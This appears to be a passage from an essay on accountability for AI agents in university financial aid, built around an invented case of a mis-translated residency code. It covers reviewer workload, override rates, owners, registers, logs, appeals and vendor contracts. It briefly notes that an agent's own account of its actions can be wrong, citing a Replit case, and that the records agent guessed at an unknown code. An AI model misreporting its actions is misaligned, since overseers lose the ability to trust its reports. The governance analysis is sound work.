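The evidence for workload limits is mostly indirect. Green notes that overseers have many cases and a tight schedule (Ford School, *Green describes practical problems with algorithm oversight*, 2025). Rosbach and colleagues' results on time pressure also support limits. After adjusting for other differences, Beck and colleagues found that workers who spent longer were more accurate, but the unadjusted correlation was close to zero. The EDPS recommends a maximum number of cases per shift and no other duties during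 a review, again without trial evidence. A department can still calculate in advance how much time checking will take. If a proper check takes three minutes, 10,000 marks need 500 hours, so a plan that allows 100 hours leaves enough time to check only 2,000 of them properly.

Tracking how often staff override the AI takes little effort, but the figure is easy to misread. In the example, perfect reviewers would change 200 of the 10,000 marks, or 2.0%. Reviewers who catch 60% of the errors and wrongly change 1% of the correct marks would change 218, or 2.2%. The rates are nearly the same, although the first group leaves no wrong marks and the second leaves 178. The rate can also change over time. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* cites a study of Kentucky judges who adjusted to a risk tool's recommendations and later went back towards their old habits.

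Override rates are more useful for comparing reviewers. If a department gives each reviewer 1,000 marks at random, each batch will contain about 20 wrong ones. A reviewer who changes no marks has almost certainly not been checking them. Before blaming the reviewer, the department should find out how much time they had for each mark and what happened the last time they changed one.

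## Who answers for an agent's mistakes

Reviewers will miss some of an agent's errors, and a student may act on one before anyone notices. Someone then has to explain what happened and put it right. Universities call this accountability, but people also use the word loosely for good management of any kind. *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, Mark Bovens's 2007 article about the European Union, proposed a narrower definition that can be used to check whether accountability exists in a given case.

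Bovens defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor has to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. In a university, the actor might be the aid office and the forum an appeals panel. The consequences can be as mild as having to change a decision, but if none are possible, the office is only providing information.

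### Oversight, transparency and liability

Oversight mostly happens before or during a decision, while accountability comes afterwards. An adviser who approves an agent's work is overseeing it, but if the work turns out to be wrong and nobody can make the office explain why, there is no accountability. Accountability can also improve oversight, because people who expect to explain a decision later have a reason to take more care with it.

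Transparency gives a forum information to use but does not create the forum. If a university published the error rate of every agent it runs, a student could read that an agent gets 2% of awards wrong and still have nobody to ask about their own award.

Legal liability is narrower than accountability. Bovens treats courts as one of several kinds of forum and considers legal accountability the least ambiguous kind, because courts apply detailed standards. But a university can settle a lawsuit without explaining anything, and it can owe a student an explanation for a mistake that no court would compensate. Bovens notes that ombudsmen can be very effective at getting redress, even though they often cannot impose penalties.

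### A wrong award

This case is invented. The grant comes from the university's own money, which keeps federal aid rules out of it.

Joe Brandt has applied for state residency, and the student record system stores his status as "RP", for "residency pending". In April a records agent, which translates such codes into plain descriptions for other software, turns "RP" into "resident". An aid agent applies the grant rules correctly to that description and calculates a grant of $9,000 for the year, when Joe should get $3,000. For each award, the approval screen shows an adviser a name, an amount and a green tick. The adviser approves Joe's award and 399 others in a three-hour session, an average of 27 seconds each.

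Joe turns down a cheaper college and enrols. In November, after the university has paid the first half of the grant, an auditor notices the code. The aid office cuts the grant to $3,000 and bills Joe for $3,000 of the $4,500 he has already received. His spring payment will also be $3,000 lower than he expected.

Everyone involved can give a true explanation. The vendor that supplied both agents never received an updated list of codes. The IT office added the code "RP" in February and announced it in an email to records staff. The aid director set up a process in which a person approved every award. The adviser saw 400 awards that all looked normal.

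Bovens calls this the problem of many hands, in which so many people contribute to a result that an outsider can't work out who should answer for it. A forum can hold the whole organisation responsible, or the person at the top, who then questions the people below. It can hold any member responsible for everything, which Bovens thinks is rarely fair outside small bodies such as cabinets. It can also judge each person by their own contribution, which Bovens considers the fairest approach, but Joe can't find out from outside who did what. The university should therefore answer to Joe as a single body and work out individual contributions internally.

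### Why the adviser gets the blame

If the university skips the internal work, the adviser is the obvious person to blame, because the adviser's name is on the approval. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) names this pattern after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a moral crumple zone, the nearest human operator takes the blame for a system they had little control over, and this protects the system.

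One of Elish's examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. Operators shut off pumps that were supplying cooling water, and news coverage focused on human error. But the control room had no direct indicator of the water level that mattered, so the operators had to infer it from another tank, which stayed full and misled them. A clogged pipe that helped start the accident had caused trouble for weeks, and managers had chosen not to shut down the reactor.

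Elish accepts that the operators' actions made the accident worse, and Joe's adviser may not be blameless either. A fair test is whether other careful advisers would have caught the mistake with the same screen and the same 27 seconds. The university can check by planting similar errors in their reviews, as the previous section described. If they miss nearly all of the errors, whoever designed the review is at fault. An adviser's miss is harder to excuse when most colleagues catch the same error.

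### What each party owes

| Party | What it controlled | What it owes |
|---|---|---|
| Vendor | How the records agent treats an unfamiliar code | An explanation to the university, a fix, a warning to its other customers, and its share of the cost |
| IT office | The new code and the links between systems | An account of why nobody tested the agents after the change, and a list of every record with the code |
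| Aid director | The decision to use the agents, the approval screen and the time for each award | An explanation to Joe and to senior management, and a review process that can work |
| Adviser | One approval, with little information | An honest account of what the screen showed and what they checked |
| University | The offer, the money and the appeals process | A remedy for Joe and for anyone else the error affected |

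The missing list of codes does not fully excuse the vendor, because a records agent should stop and report any code it does not recognise, and this one guessed. The IT office made the guess possible. Within the university, the aid director probably has the most to answer for, because nobody else could have given the adviser more time or put the residency code on the screen. At five minutes per award, proper checks would have taken about 33 hours in total, so the director could have seen in advance that a three-hour session would not be enough.

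Deciding who should bear the $6,000 is harder. Other students with pending residency get $3,000, and every extra dollar for Joe could have gone to one of them. But Joe chose a college because of the university's offer, could not have seen the code, and can no longer accept the cheaper place. If he has to repay the money, the whole cost falls on the one person who had no control over the process.

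The better answer is to honour the award for the year and correct it for the next, telling Joe early enough for him to transfer. The money should come from the general budget, so that other grant holders do not pay for the mistake. Joe's claim would be weaker if his award letter had described him as a state resident and he had kept quiet about it.

In 2024 a tribunal in British Columbia ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger, Jake Moffatt, who had relied on wrong information from its chatbot about bereavement fares. The tribunal rejected the suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. The ruling does not bind courts elsewhere, but a university that blamed its aid agent for a mistake would make much the same argument.

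### An owner and a register

Each agent needs a named owner who must explain its mistakes and can stop it. The registrar could own the records agent, and the aid director the aid agent. Joe's award went wrong between the two agents, so the aid director should also own the whole process from the student's record to the award. An owner must be able to pause the agent, refuse an update and get staff time for checks. Otherwise, the blame for its mistakes just moves to a more senior person who has little control over it.

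A register lists every agent with its owner and permissions. An entry for the aid agent might look like this:

| Item | Aid agent |
|---|---|
| Owner and deputy | Aid director, associate director |
| Job | Calculates university grants |
| Reads | Family income, credits, and residency as described by the records agent |
| Can change | Draft awards only |
| Takes effect | When an adviser approves |
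| Last test | January, on 300 past awards |
| Who can switch it off | Owner, deputy, IT officer on duty |

With this entry, the IT staff who added "RP" in February could have looked up which agents depended on residency and seen that the last test was older than the code. The register is useful only if it stays accurate, so someone should compare it with the access each agent actually has. For Canvas, the report mentioned earlier helps with this by showing which functions each key has used.

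### Logs that can reconstruct a decision

For Joe's award, the log should contain the original code, the description the records agent produced, the version of the grant rules and of the AI model, the amount, what appeared on the adviser's screen, and when the adviser approved it. Someone who had nothing to do with the award should be able to work out from the log how it came to $9,000. The software that carries out the agent's actions should write the log, because an agent's own account of what it did can be wrong, as in the Replit case.

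The university also has to keep logs long enough. The EU AI Act's minimum for high-risk systems is six months, so a log from April could be deleted before November. For financial aid, a university should keep logs at least until the year's awards are final and the appeal deadline has passed.

Detailed logs can expose private information. An MIT report on AI in teaching and research training (2026) discusses this problem for Parley, the university's own platform for using AI models. In theory, MIT's IT staff can see every request and answer, and people tell AI systems about their health and relationships. The report calls for a clear policy on what MIT logs, how long it keeps the logs and when it should intervene if someone seems to be in danger. It also suggests exploring ways to anonymise logs, or clearly labelling assignments in which instructors will see the logs.

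An aid office has an easier task, because it can log the agent's actions and the facts behind an award without keeping everything a student typed. Access to the log also matters, because the person who hears Joe's appeal needs to see his log but his lecturers do not.

### Notice and appeal

Students need to know that an agent prepared a decision, which facts it used and how to challenge it. The facts are the most useful. If Joe's letter had included "We treated you as a state resident", he could have corrected the mistake in April, before he turned down the other college. A general warning that AI can make mistakes would not have helped, since he had no way to check the calculation.

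MIT's committee strongly recommends that instructors tell students how and why they use AI in grading, feedback or substantial course content. Students see a double standard when instructors use AI but restrict students' use of it. The issue there is trust in teaching more than errors in records, but students could react similarly to an aid office that hides its use of an agent.

Appeals should go to a person who can change the result. Recalculating Joe's award would give $3,000 again, so the reviewer needs the power to make an exception and a budget to pay for it. The appeal should therefore probably go to someone outside the aid office, which also avoids asking the aid director to judge a process that the director designed.

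The appeal form should name the office that decides, since at Adelphi it was unclear who was supposed to review the evidence. The nursing student at Australian Catholic University waited six months. To avoid a similar delay, Joe's university should set itself a deadline of, say, 15 working days, and suspend his bill until it has decided.

### Incident reports

An appeal corrects one student's award, whereas an incident report starts a search for everyone else affected by the same error. If 60 students had the code "RP", most may not have noticed anything, and a few may already have left because of the bill.

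The owner should first stop the agent, or at least the part that reads residency, and then have staff search all the April offers, including those to people who never enrolled. An agent that misreads one code as "resident" may misread another as "non-resident", and applicants who got too low an offer may have gone elsewhere. They would have had no reason to complain, so an appeals process would not find them.

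Staff also have to feel safe reporting mistakes. An adviser who expects a reprimand for approving an award has a reason to say nothing if they later notice that it looks odd. The university can promise not to discipline people for honest errors they report promptly, but still reserve the right to discipline someone who approved 400 awards without looking at them when they had time to check.

The university should publish a short account of each serious incident without identifying students. Other offices can then check whether their own agents have the same weakness.

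The full set of arrangements is for agents that contribute to consequential decisions. An agent that books seminar rooms needs only an owner, an entry in the register and an easy way to cancel a booking.

### What to put in the contract

Unless the contract prevents it, a vendor can withhold logs, change the model without warning or refuse to pay for harm. The American Association of University Professors (AAUP), a professional association that is also a union on some campuses, addresses payment in *Artificial Intelligence and Academic Professions* (2025). It recommends that vendors prove they have insurance for harm their technology causes, and that contracts specify penalties and how to assess them. It also recommends indemnity clauses, which make the vendor cover the cost of harms such as data breaches and discrimination.

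If all 60 students received $6,000 too much, honouring the awards for a year would cost $360,000. If the contract capped the vendor's liability at a year's fees of $80,000, the university would have to cover at least $280,000. The insurance requirement also matters, because a small company may be unable to pay even what it owes.

The AAUP goes too far in suggesting that the vendor should be liable in "many if not all cases". In Joe's case, the university introduced a new code without telling the vendor. A vendor that had to pay for its customers' mistakes would raise its prices or refuse to sign. Dividing the cost by what each side controlled is fairer and gives both a reason to be careful. Even if an indemnity makes the vendor pay for everything, the university still owes Joe an explanation.

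The contract should also require the vendor to give notice before it changes the model or adds features. Instructure's agent, for example, gained major new powers within a few months. The vendor should hand over logs on request, let the university run its own tests, and report promptly when another customer finds a serious fault. The AAUP also wants faculty and other academic workers to have access to vendor contracts and to information about the technology's cost and the alternatives. At a minimum, no confidentiality clause should stop a university from telling a student how it reached a decision.

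### Who decides what agents may do

These arrangements cover mistakes made after a university adopts an agent. Faculty and administrators also disagree about who should decide whether to adopt one.

The AAUP bases its position on its 1966 statement on university government, which gives faculty primary responsibility for the curriculum and methods of instruction. The 2025 report extends that responsibility to AI and other educational technology. It calls for a committee of faculty, staff and students, elected by their own groups, with a say in every stage of buying and using such technology. The committee would have money for evaluations and real powers, such as an agreement that the university will cancel the contract for any product the committee finds harmful or unhelpful.

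The report draws on a December 2024 survey in which 71% of respondents said administrations overwhelmingly led decisions about AI. About 500 of the 5,000 randomly chosen members the AAUP invited replied, so people with complaints may be overrepresented. The AAUP acknowledges that the results may not represent its whole membership. *From the Editor*, a later AAUP article, repeats the charge that universities often exclude faculty senates and unions from important technology decisions altogether.

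Administrators have a reasonable case for central control. A single office can negotiate one contract, check security once and keep one register, whereas thirty departments each buying their own agent would probably do none of this well. Agents also cross departmental boundaries, as Joe's award did, and products change more often than most committees meet.

The University of Arizona has such an office. Its chief AI officer, David Ebert, leads work on an AI roadmap and thinks the technology should help workers, not replace them, according to *U of A's AI chief* (Sannappanavar, 2026). In the university's *Q&A*, he compares AI to the smartphone revolution, but "arriving all at once". The initial roadmap teams included 262 faculty, staff and students, and more than 1,000 people attended town halls. The university plans to update the roadmap every semester using feedback from the town halls.

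This is much wider consultation than most AAUP respondents described. But Bovens distinguishes consultation before a decision from accountability for its results. A town hall would become a forum in Bovens's sense if Ebert's office had to explain there what its agents had done, and if the people asking could make the office change what it was doing.

Universities that decide without consent can also lose time later. McLean reports that in April 2026 students and employees at Emory University called on administrators to remove AI-powered surveillance cameras, and that in May students and faculty at Columbia protested against the use of AI to announce graduates' names.

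MIT's report suggests that a university can speed up decisions without imposing them from the top. Many instructors told the committee that even small changes to curriculum requirements were slow and burdensome to get approved. The committee urged faculty governance to review its procedures in autumn 2026 and allow quicker experiments, with thorough evaluation. It also wants a permanent committee on AI and education, and AI leads in each school or possibly each department. It rejects a single rule for the whole university in favour of a shared framework within which departments and instructors make their own choices.

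These are recommendations for teaching and research training, not for aid offices. Levy, the chair of the faculty, scheduled the report for the faculty meeting on 16 September, with discussion forums to follow (*AI use policy and resources for instructors*, 2026).

### What union agreements can add

A union can usually enforce a signed agreement through a grievance procedure, but a senate resolution is often only advice. The AAUP therefore wants its bargaining chapters to turn the report's recommendations into a list of demands that their lawyers can adapt. Where there is no union, it wants chapters to work through academic senates and set up ways to enforce the rules. The AAUP also offers bargaining guides, sample resolutions and sample audit requests.

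Several of its proposals would protect people in the position of Joe's adviser. The oversight committee would look for technology that intensifies work, and the university would have to ban or restrict it. The proposals would also protect staff from retaliation for using their rights. An agreement could go further by setting a minimum review time for each award and barring the university from disciplining staff who miss an error when management gave them less time than that.

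Other proposals in the report need more work. In one sentence, the AAUP opposes relying "primarily or exclusively" on AI in decisions about faculty appointments, but in a bullet point below, it rules out using data from such technologies as the basis for those decisions at all. A negotiator would have to choose between the two positions. The AAUP also wants faculty, staff and students to be able to opt out of technology without a penalty. An instructor can opt out of an AI marking tool fairly easily, but an adviser who opts out of the aid agent leaves 400 awards for someone else to calculate. In that case, it would be more practical to give students the right to ask for a person.

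Unions also don't represent Joe, because he is not an employee. An agreement that protected the adviser but left Joe $6,000 worse off would fail to solve the more important problem, which is a good reason to have elected students on the committee as well.

### Dividing the decisions

The AAUP is most persuasive about teaching. Faculty should decide whether an agent may propose marks, because that is an academic question. Faculty have no special knowledge of residency codes, so decisions about the aid agent should include the people who process awards and students who receive them. An experienced aid officer might have asked at the first meeting what the agent did with pending cases. No good evidence yet shows whether universities with strong faculty control make fewer mistakes with AI than centrally run ones, so the argument rests on who knows the work and who bears the consequences.

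The central office can handle security, contracts and the register, and can approve low-stakes agents on its own. The elected committee should review agents that contribute to consequential decisions. It should have a fixed period, perhaps 30 days, to approve them, reject them or allow a trial that ends automatically. The committee should also receive the incident reports, but the members who approve agents should not review those reports, because they would be judging their own decisions.

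Adding a permission should need the same approval as adding a new agent, but stopping an agent should not need a meeting. The owner, the deputy or the IT officer on duty should be able to switch off the aid agent within minutes, and the committee can decide later whether to turn it back on.
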